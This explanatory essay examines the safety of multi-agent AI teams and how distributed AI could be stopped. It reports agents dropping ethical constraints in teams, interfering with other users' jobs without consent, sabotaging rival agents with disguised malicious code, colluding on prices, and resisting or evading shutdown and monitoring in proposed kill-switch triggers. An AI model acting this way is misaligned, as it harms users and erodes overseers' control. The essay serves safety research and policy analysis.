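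In one task, a regional bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. A team of agents planned to identify customers from low-income postcodes and sell them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. On scales from 0 to 1, Shen and colleagues gave the single agent 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business, and the team 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business.

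Single agents refused such jobs more often, but a refusal inside a team had little effect. The agent that refused had no authority to halt the work, and the others stopped emailing it and finished the proposal without it. But refusals account for only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores. When both the single agent and the team did the work, the team's proposals were still ethically worse, and human raters who did not know who had written each proposal agreed.

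Dividing the work seems to have caused much of the trouble. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, but those with a narrow job, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did not. Any constraint that the manager left out of a sub-task tended to disappear. A single agent, which saw the whole problem, always considered the ethics.

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, some flat and some hierarchical, with between 3 and 16 agents, and found that neither hierarchy nor size strongly affected the gap. The choice of model mattered more. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost vanished in the consulting tasks and one of the programming tasks, but stayed the same size in the other programming task. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. Better training of individual models can therefore help,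 but not reliably.

### One manager and eight coders

In a November 2026 follow-up, Srinivasan and colleagues asked why the gap arises and what closes it. They used the two programming tasks and the team of one manager and eight coders, and ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times.

In the first task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and every missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. In the second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to attract views while avoiding misinformation, but the most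 popular articles were mostly false.

The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. The table shows how much less safe the ordinary team was than a single agent, measured by the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Gap on the sepsis task (percentage points) | Gap on the recommender (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
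| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing a single agent, or even by testing the team on a different task. The large sepsis gaps for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also weaken the hope raised by Opus 4.5's results, although Shen and colleagues organised their teams differently.

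Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a shared duty to the others. Coders who each owned one module often never ran the finished program on real patient records, so they did not see that it was sending sick people home. Those who did see it were less likely than a single agent to try to fix it. Staying within assigned jobs left nobody responsible for the patients, but developers often want agents to work this way because an agent that rewrites its colleagues' code without asking can also do harm.

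To test this explanation, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, seen it fail patients and tried to repair it. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than ordinary teams across the five models. The advantage fell to 4 points once the researchers allowed for differences in these three behaviours, so the behaviours account for 84% of it. On the recommender they account for only 16%, which could be chance. The sepsis result isn't proof either, because the researchers assigned runs to teams or single agents at random but could not assign the behaviours. Something else may have led to both the behaviours and the higher safety scores in some runs.

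### Who should own the team's safety?

The study's most useful comparison for central and distributed authority is between three ways of assigning responsibility: escalating to the manager, making every coder responsible, and giving a single safety lead power over all the code.

Neither having coders escalate problems to the manager nor making everyone responsible reliably closed the safety gap between the team and its members. Escalation gave one agent a clear duty, but it worked only if a coder first noticed a problem, and the manager could read the code but not edit it. When everyone was responsible, all eight coders could make repairs, but each could leave the checking to the other seven. The safety lead, by contrast, had both its own duty and the means to carry it out. The weaknesses of the first two arrangements are plausible reasons for their failures, but the statistical analysis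 of the three behaviours covered neither arrangement.

The researchers also had the manager write a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work. The next table gives the average improvement over the ordinary team. Its last column shows how much of the sepsis improvement the three behaviours account for.

| Change to the ordinary team | Sepsis (points) | Recommender (points) | Share of sepsis gain explained |
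|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 | 74% |
| Written specification | 15.2 | 5.3 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 | 76% |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 | 62% |

The lead and the specification seem to work in different ways. A lead made the team more likely to test and repair the product. The specification barely changed either behaviour, but probably made each coder more cautious within its own module. Combining them was the most reliable arrangement on both tasks. A lead alone is not always enough, since it produced no measurable improvement on the recommender.

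In the consulting tasks, the researchers tried adding an ethics lead who was outside the normal chain of command and had authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, this change alone raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's. The role resembles the independent technical authority that investigators recommended for NASA after the loss of Columbia.

Adding reviewers was much less effective. Reviews by other coders, dedicated reviewers or the manager did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions emphasised safety. In an example from Shen and colleagues, one agent proposed an article-recommendation method that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had already written a more balanced method, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

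Giving one agent a leader's title may also achieve little by itself. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Making one agent the chief executive hardly affected the result, and the games were bad either way. The experiment measured quality and teamwork, not safety. Its chief executive had only a general power to assign work, whereas the safety lead had a specific problem to solve.

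Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so other companies' models may respond differently. They also treated a single agent's choice as the ideal, which is debatable when two goals conflict. A program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score while spending four times the budget. On the sepsis task, teams with a lead and a specification scored higher on safety than single agents did by default, and a hospital might or might not want that. It would probably want the agents to report the conflict and ask which goal to give up.

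### One agent for everyone, or one each?

The agents in those teams all had the same employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different people but share a scarce resource. It compares one agent acting for everybody, called a coordinator, with teams in which each person has their own agent and the agents can message one another.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, patients' agents tried to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving a routine patient and finding them another slot. In a third, four programmers each needed a correction added to shared software before a deadline. The figures are percentages of the best possible result, except for the clinic, where they are the percentage of urgent patients booked in time with the displaced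 patient rebooked.

| Setting and model | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One each, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for 4 or 8 users |
| Shared budget, Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | Better than one agent for 4 or 8 users |
| Clinic, Opus 5 | 84% | 71% | 95% |
| Clinic, Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% | 92% |
| Shared software, Opus 5 | 92% | 81% | 97% |
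| Shared software, Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% | 97% |

With the shared budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. By contrast, agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a good total score could hide unfair treatment of individual users.

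The remedy for the budget problem was an extra lead agent, which had no jobs of its own and told the others what to prioritise. In some versions only the lead could start or stop jobs, and in others it could only advise. Both kinds of team did better than teams with no lead. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, both kinds beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. In these tests, then, a central adviser was enough even without the power to stop jobs. It would be risky to assume the same at the engineer's lab, where a product manager under pressure to launch can ignore advice.

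For the shared software, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if they all knew the order of priority.

At the clinic, the agents often had the information they needed but did not act on it. When facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent knew everything relevant by the end in 80% of the cases where Opus 5 failed to book the patient. Teams did much better, and overtook the coordinator, when each agent was told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on what it learned from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. The coordinator's score comes from runs without these instructions, and it might have improved with them too.

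More communication sometimes made matters worse. Opus 5 teams that could read shared patient notes but not exchange messages successfully booked 81% of patients, compared with 70% for teams that could also exchange messages. In a fourth setting, agents placing group orders and bookings often finished before reading a colleague's message. When a check blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's previously failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the check.

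Compromise was possible in these experiments, but users' goals are sometimes incompatible. Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. All the models tested began sabotaging their rivals, for example by disabling their accounts or disguising malicious code as another agent's work. Mythos 5 ended 98% of its runs with a truce, sometimes after locking the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended.

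### When every agent gets the same message

Two experiments from autumn 2026 show how a central body can cause problems by telling every agent the same facts, even if the facts are true.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose repeatedly between two identical roads. If *n* of the 50 take a road, the journey lasts

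20 + 80 × *n*/50 minutes

so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. When each agent heard which road had been quieter the day before, journeys averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence, warning that many drivers would see this tip and switch to the quieter road. Almost all the agents avoided that road, and the average journey rose to 95 minutes. Any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but the crowd stayed where it was for 100 rounds.

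The agents were copies of a small OpenAI model. Anthropic's and Google's models shifted in the same direction without getting stuck on one road. Groups of 20 people given the same warning stayed close to an even split. In groups of 5 people and 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes, and the agents averaged 80.

Warning only some of the agents worked much better than warning them all. In groups of 20, the average journey was 71 minutes when all the agents received plain traffic figures, 65 minutes when five received the warning instead, and 95 minutes when all 20 did. A safety office might have the same problem if it sent one alert to every agent that monitors a lab's systems. They could all search the same records and leave the rest unread.

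In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, the shared evidence was correct and each agent was right to believe it. Nine agents each had one job to finish in the last round before a deadline. Server A had just recovered from a failure and could handle six jobs, while server B could handle two. If *m* agents chose A and *b* chose B, the number of jobs completed was

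min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2)

A team with seven agents on server A and two on server B would finish eight jobs. When the researchers shared proof that A was working again, nearly all the agents running four of the five models went to A, finishing about six jobs and leaving B idle. Agents running Google's model made the opposite mistake and favoured B, the smaller server.

Keeping the proof secret would usually have been a poor solution. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, sharing it raised the average number of completed jobs from about two to six. But when A could handle only three jobs, sharing the proof lowered another OpenAI model's average from 4.7 to 3.8. The proof showed that A was available, but not which agents should use it.

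Small differences between the agents helped some models. Giving each Sol agent a different random number, with no instruction on how to use it, raised the average to 7.3 jobs. Giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1, because whole groups changed course together. Anthropic's smaller model, Haiku, did not use the numbers. An explicit rule assigning every agent to a server by number worked for Sol and Haiku but not for every model.

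### One model everywhere

The traffic and server experiments both used copies of one model within each group, and many companies will do the same, because one model is easier to buy and maintain than several. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes two resulting dangers. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them independently.

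Anthropic's experiments show how alike such agents can be. In an early version of the game-building project, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. When agents shared a job queue and had no other way to coordinate, they all flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Agents competing as sellers quickly agreed on minimum prices, and when Anthropic removed their private channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny using a public list.

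This similarity makes a second opinion less useful. The unilateralist's curse is weaker when labs make the same errors, but a majority vote among them also catches fewer mistakes. Likewise, if a company uses nine copies of a model to check a result, it may get something much closer to one opinion than nine. Anthropic acknowledges that agents with different histories and information would vary more than those in the experiments.

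Groups can also overlook important information that only one member has. Anthropic divided facts among four agents so that the facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice, while facts known only to individuals favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups built on other models only 17% to 36% of the time. Similarly, if only one agent on a release panel knew about the engineer's few strange test runs and the rest had seen hundreds of clean results, the panel might well vote to release.

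Other simulations have found similar effects. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that pressure to conform can move a population of individually aligned agents into a stable misaligned state. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction can create, magnify or reverse a model's biases, and that these effects do not grow steadily with group size. Safe results from a test with five agents may therefore be weak evidence that fifty would be safe.

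Different models are less likely to miss the same problems than copies of one model, so mixing models within a team is an obvious precaution. Most of the team experiments used one model per team, however, so they do not show how much mixing models would improve safety. Models trained on similar data may also make some of the same mistakes, and a mixed team is harder to test.

### Dangerous abilities that no single agent has

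The agents described so far had the abilities their developers expected but used them badly together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers a more serious possibility, that a network of agents acquires abilities none of its members has. In its example of how abilities combine, four agents produce a financial report. One finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse trends, and a fourth assigns the work and assembles the result. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network with enough specialists could reach artificial general intelligence before any single model does. They call this "patchwork AGI".

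The main argument is economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and connect them. Common standards let agents find and hire one another, so nobody has to design the whole system. The change might come suddenly if someone introduced a better way to divide up work, and testing each agent separately would not reveal it.

There is some evidence that groups can do more than individuals. Paliskara and colleagues cite OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which many agents worked together to produce. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 cooperating agents found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, while agents working separately found 21. But the cooperating agents used about four times as much computing and could choose where to search. In the parts of the code that both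 sets of agents searched, they found about as many flaws per unit of computing. A single developer also deliberately set up each of these groups. There is much weaker evidence that a network could become generally intelligent without anyone intending it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that, even without general intelligence, a group of AI agents may lack safety properties that each member has, such as being easy to monitor or correct, and may have dangerous abilities that no member has. A regulator that approves models one at a time would miss both problems.

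Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose to control the network by designing the market in which agents trade services. Their controls include:

- a registry that links each agent to a legally identified owner
- barriers between the market and the open internet, with people checking important actions
- charges for behaviour that burdens others, such as filling a shared database with repetitive text
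- deposits that agents lose if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently
- circuit breakers that slow or pause trading when activity looks abnormal

They suggest keeping some of the triggers secret, because agents could otherwise stay just below them. They also argue that a network may be easier to govern than one very capable model, since overseers can watch agents trade but cannot easily see what happens inside a model. This is plausible for payments and messages, but less convincing for coordination that needs no messages, like the price-matching in Anthropic's experiment. The researchers anticipate this problem.

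The controls are a proposal, and many do not yet exist in working form. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents might lose business to careless ones unless customers pay extra for certified agents. The people who approve important actions could receive more requests than they can review, which is the bandwidth problem again. The barriers would also need to enclose agents that already deal with strangers on the open internet.

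Who could impose the controls depends on who owns the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole. A company can immediately appoint a safety lead for its own team of agents. Companies that share a platform would first have to agree on the lead's powers, and on the open internet there may be nobody with the authority to appoint one.

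A market with a registry, barriers and circuit breakers would supply the missing authority, but somebody would have to run it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that too much centralisation would expose the market to capture by powerful people or by the network of agents. Whoever captured it could switch off its safeguards or turn them against others, for example by removing a competitor's agents from the registry. The researchers want the market's governors to be accountable and incorruptible, but they do not explain how to achieve this.

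## Can AI run by many operators be stopped as a whole?

The operator of a market for AI agents could halt the agents trading in it, but agents elsewhere would keep running. The same problem arises when several organisations run copies of a single model. To stop such a system as a whole, someone must be able to see where it is running, someone must have the right to order a halt, and the order must reach every part that can keep running on its own.

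Stopping every operator becomes much harder as their number grows. If each operator has an independent 95% chance of receiving an order and obeying it in time, the chance that all *n* stop is 0.95^*n*, which is 81% for four operators, 36% for 20 and less than 1% for 100. The calculation has the same form as the unilateralist's curse, because the halt fails if even one operator carries on. Operators under one government will tend to obey or refuse together, so a complete stop is somewhat more likely than these figures suggest.

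A partial stop may still be useful. If three companies run 90% of the copies, halting those three ends 90% of the activity. That could cripple an attack that needs thousands of agents at once, but it offers little protection against harms that need only one copy, such as teaching someone to make a pathogen.

### Four ways to run a model

Suppose the engineer's lab went ahead with its release, and two months later outside scientists confirmed that her pathogen result was real. The lab's options would then depend on where the model is running.

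| Where the model runs | Who could stop it | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | The developer | Programs that its agents have already started elsewhere |
| Cloud partners' servers as well | The developer and all the partners together | The copy of any partner that does not act |
| Anywhere, because the weights are open | Each holder of a copy, separately | Every copy whose holder does not act |
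| Many owners' machines, with no coordinator | Possibly nobody | The rest of the network after some owners leave |

A lab that runs a model on its own servers can refuse all further requests, though it cannot take back answers that users have saved. The main obstacle to shutting the model off is the disruption to customers, which grows as they build the model into their work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) considers an extreme case, in which institutions depend on AI so heavily that people lose any realistic way of taking back control.

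Cloud partners can make a model harder to stop because the developer may not operate every copy. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told a UK parliamentary committee how they would respond if Britain's intelligence agencies or its AI Security Institute warned them that a model was dangerous. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said that the company could pause a model's training or deployment if it controlled the model, but that it does not always control models that someone else makes available. Lord Booth Smith, for Anthropic, promised to withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. Both men said that a company's ability to switch off a model depends on who hosts it.

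A developer can sometimes halt its models even when other companies host them. Anthropic's withdrawal in June covered the cloud services that sold its models, though the threat of criminal penalties probably made everyone involved more cooperative. A warning from a British agency would put much less pressure on an American cloud company, so a developer would do well to specify in its contracts who must switch off what, and how fast.

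Once the engineer's lab has published the weights, it has no contract with most of the people who hold them. Websites can remove the download and large cloud companies can refuse to run the model, but existing copies will still work. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that publishing the weights does not let everyone run the model at large scale. Running it for many users takes specialised chips, which are usually in large data centres and cost more than most people can afford. Governments can therefore act through the data centres. This would limit a swarm of agents much more than it would limit one person seeking help with a pathogen.

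A government could instead restrict the publication of weights. In July 2026 the technology writer Masnick described an open letter, organised by Nvidia, against limits the Trump administration was considering. Most of the AI industry supported the letter, though OpenAI and Google signed late and Anthropic did not sign. American limits would also not apply to foreign releases, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open weights.

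### Training without a centre

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training that people often confuse. In what they call distributed training, one company coordinates work across several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Because that company has authority over all the machines, it can stop the run with one decision. In decentralised training, many owners contribute machines and no central body coordinates them.

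Training a model on chips in different places has become easier because of methods that let groups of chips work separately for longer before combining their results. These methods can cut the communication needed by a factor of up to 500, which makes ordinary internet connections fast enough for some training. By 2025 startups had used them to train models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. The models scored worse than others of similar size, and no project had yet removed every central point of control. A project that still has a coordinating company can be halted through that company. If a project had no central point of control, each owner could withdraw their own machines, but nobody would have the authority or the means to withdraw all of them.

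Kryś and colleagues nevertheless expected the largest computing companies to keep their lead. Decentralised methods change how people can combine chips but don't reduce the number they need, and a large company can adopt any useful method itself. If they are right, the most capable models will still be developed where a few identifiable people can stop them. A model would then be easiest to stop completely before release, and harder to stop with each new operator who receives a copy.

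### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have already had to stop automated systems that belong to many owners. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two main US market regulators, published a joint report on the episode that September.

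At 2:32pm a large investment fund began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another.

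This trading back and forth raised the volume, and the fund's program sold faster in response. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's target for the next minute would be to sell 900. If fast traders resold contracts among themselves until volume reached 30,000, the target would rise to 2,700, although no new buyer had arrived. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Each program was following its instructions, but the price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

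At 2:45:28pm an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contracts trade, stopped trading in them for five seconds because the waiting orders would have pushed the price too far at once. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers came forward. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise. The order of events in the regulators' account is consistent with the pause having broken the feedback loop, but one episode isn't proof, since low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. The original cause is less certain than the feedback. A British trader later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders in the same market that day.

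The trouble in individual shares continued after the halt in Chicago. Many firms' systems had paused automatically because prices looked wrong, which was prudent for each firm but left few buyers. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier, some at a penny a share. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in certain shares under its own rules, while other exchanges continued to trade them.

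Market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading on every exchange, existed in 2010 but were not triggered. The first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9% at its worst. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rule did not apply to falls of that size after 2:30pm.

| | In May 2010 | Since April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Dow Jones | S&P 500 |
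| Falls that trigger a halt | 10%, 20% and 30% | 7%, 13% and 20% |
| First halt | 30 minutes or an hour, and none after 2:30pm | 15 minutes, and none from 3:25pm |

Regulators also introduced pauses for single shares that applied on all exchanges at once, and later replaced them with limits on how far a share's price can move in a short time. The market-wide breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. But a badly designed breaker can do harm. China introduced one in January 2016 that closed the market after a 7% fall, and dropped it within a week because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before trading stopped.

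The comparison with AI supports automatic, short halts that cover every venue, but it has serious limits. Every E-mini trade passed through one exchange, which could see all the orders and refuse to match them. No company or government can monitor and block all AI activity in this way. The exchange could also watch prices, while there is no agreed measure of how close a group of agents is to causing a disaster. Finally, the exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades afterwards, but nobody can undo a data theft or make someone forget how to produce a pathogen.

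### California's proposed shutdown power

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that, according to the California State Assembly, would have required frontier developers to build in a means of shutdown before training. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that Newsom revived the idea in September 2026, amid alarm over rogue agents. In November his administration went further and recommended that the state itself be able to order a shutdown.

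UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says a shutdown would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* says the developer would also have to be unable or unwilling to contain the danger. The engineer's handful of strange runs would not meet this test, but it would probably be met if outside scientists confirmed the danger after release and her lab refused to act.

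An order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate each case. The June order against Anthropic had no such limits on its scope or duration.

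A heavy penalty may persuade a developer that is unwilling to shut down its AI, but it won't help one that has lost control of the copies. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that developers would therefore have to prepare shutdown plans with their cloud providers, covering training runs, agents and public access, and have independent experts test them regularly. The administration's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

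Speed is another problem. OpenAI took nearly three hours to stop its own agent in September, and a state official would first have had to learn of the breach, gather evidence and establish that the company was failing to respond. The power is more useful against a danger that lasts for days, or as a threat that makes companies act sooner, than against a fast cyberattack. Automatic halts like the exchange's are more promising against such an attack.

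The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who supports California's new rules, expects companies to challenge them in court. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, he thinks companies would most likely argue that the rules violate free speech, that California is regulating beyond its borders, or that the shutdown power denies them due process. The court review helps with due process, but the speech and border objections would remain. The border objection matters here because a halt that covered only users in California would not stop the model as a whole.

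The recommendations are not law. Newsom's administration has drafted legislation, and on 1 December he promised an executive order to let agencies prepare before it passes, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and has promised "real shutdown authority". Wiblin notes that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, though a special session or a two-thirds vote could make it take effect sooner.

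### What governments can order now

The European Union has the clearest existing power. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first discuss voluntary measures with the company. Its power covers the European market, so a company could withdraw a model there and keep offering it elsewhere. A recall of open weights would also depend on people the provider cannot identify.

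The US federal government has no general law for shutting down a dangerous model. The export controls it used in June might have let a company keep serving Americans if the company could check its users' nationality. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* argues that there is still no clear regulator or transparent process. In August, five senators asked the administration what standards it uses to decide that a model threatens national security.

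Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require companies to keep a means of shutting down their own systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Lieu argued that companies currently have no legal duty to keep such a means, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026).

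Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the possible triggers for an emergency order, including a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. Officials would have to match the order to the danger, for example by having the company disable one ability before shutting down the whole system. They could also require the company to move dependent services to a backup or an older model, which would make a halt less disruptive for customers. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day.

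The bill has large gaps. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn their operator at least $500 million a year from outside users. Someone running a downloaded copy at home would be exempt. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill excludes incidents inside structured tests and models that a company has not offered to others. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

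### Who could misuse an off switch?

A power to stop AI can do harm even if its holder cannot start anything. An official could switch off a company's AI because the company had criticised the government, or threaten to switch it off during a contract dispute. A president who could halt every model except the government's own would gain a large advantage over everyone else. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes these worries hard to dismiss.

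Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a related objection to the federal bill. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he predicts that officials are "far more likely" to misuse the power than to stop an intrusion with it. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. The second worry applies to almost any safety rule, and a company can exceed the minimum if its customers or staff want it to. The first is more serious, because an emergency power is easiest to abuse when there is little time to check the evidence.

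How much the switch could be abused depends on what it can reach and who operates it. Under the federal bill, officials would send an order for the company to carry out and would have no direct access to its servers. A company that thought an order unlawful could refuse and risk the fines, which is a weak protection but better than none. California's version adds a judge and a duty to end the halt. A single control built into every copy of every model would have none of these protections. It would also be an obvious target for hackers, who could use it to cut off hospitals and power companies along with everyone else.

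Extending such a control to open weights would require the most intrusion for the least benefit. A government would need to know what people were running on their own machines, and most of those copies run at too small a scale to matter, except for the few harms that require only one copy. An order that covers developers and large data centres would reach most of the world's AI activity with far less surveillance. It would still miss someone using a single copy to work on dangerous pathogens, so protection against that danger has to be in place before the weights are published.

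Some people want AI to be hard to stop. Kryś and colleagues describe decentralised projects as a possible counterweight to the power of large companies, and cite arguments that widely held AI could protect people and nations from losing political influence. A network that no government can switch off would protect its users from justified shutdown orders as well as abusive ones.

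## Which arrangements combine central limits with local power to stop?

A single person who holds the off switch may abuse it or fail to use it, but if many people each hold one, somebody will sooner or later use it by mistake. If reviewers vote on whether to use the switch, the best voting threshold depends on how often they miss dangers, how often they raise false alarms and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

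*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares two ways of approving projects. In what the paper calls a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every evaluator approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. A lab where any reviewer can block a release is a hierarchy in this sense, even if all the reviewers have the same rank.

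### Five reviewers

Suppose the engineer's lab appoints five reviewers who reach their verdicts independently. Each objects to 70% of dangerous releases and, by mistake, to 10% of safe ones. If *k* of the *n* reviewers must object to stop a release, the chance of a stop is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed over *j* from *k* to *n*

where *p* is the chance that one reviewer objects and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* reviewers from *n*.

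| Objections needed to stop | Dangerous releases caught | Safe releases halted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 41% |
| 2 | 97% | 8% |
| 3 | 84% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 53% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.001% |

If one release in 20 is dangerous, letting two objections stop a release, instead of requiring three, is worthwhile when a missed danger costs more than about 10 times as much as a needless halt. Letting a single objection stop a release is worthwhile only when a missed danger costs more than about 220 times as much. If a needless halt costs $50 million, the missed danger would have to cost more than about $11 billion. Few product faults would cost that much, but a pandemic would cost far more.

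These figures are too optimistic if the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose the reviewers judge independently half the time, and the other half they all rely on one test and return a shared verdict that is as reliable as a single reviewer's.

| Objections needed to stop | Dangerous releases caught | Safe releases halted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 25% |
| 3 | 77% | 5% |
| 5 | 43% | 5% |

When one objection is enough to stop a release, the panel now misses about one danger in seven, compared with one in 400 before. With five more reviewers of the same kind, it would still catch 85% of dangers, but the share of safe releases it halts would rise to 38%. The lab would do better to give one reviewer the time and equipment to run a different test.

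### A short pause and a longer halt

A lab can get most of the benefit of a single veto with much less delay to safe releases by letting any one reviewer pause a release briefly and requiring several to extend the pause. Suppose one objection holds a release for 14 days while the reviewers investigate, and three of the five reviewers must agree to halt it for a further 90 days. If the investigation raises each reviewer's chance of recognising a danger to 90% and halves each reviewer's false-alarm rate to 5%, the lab catches about 99% of dangerous releases. A safe release is delayed by about six days on average, compared with 37 if any single objection caused a 90-day halt.

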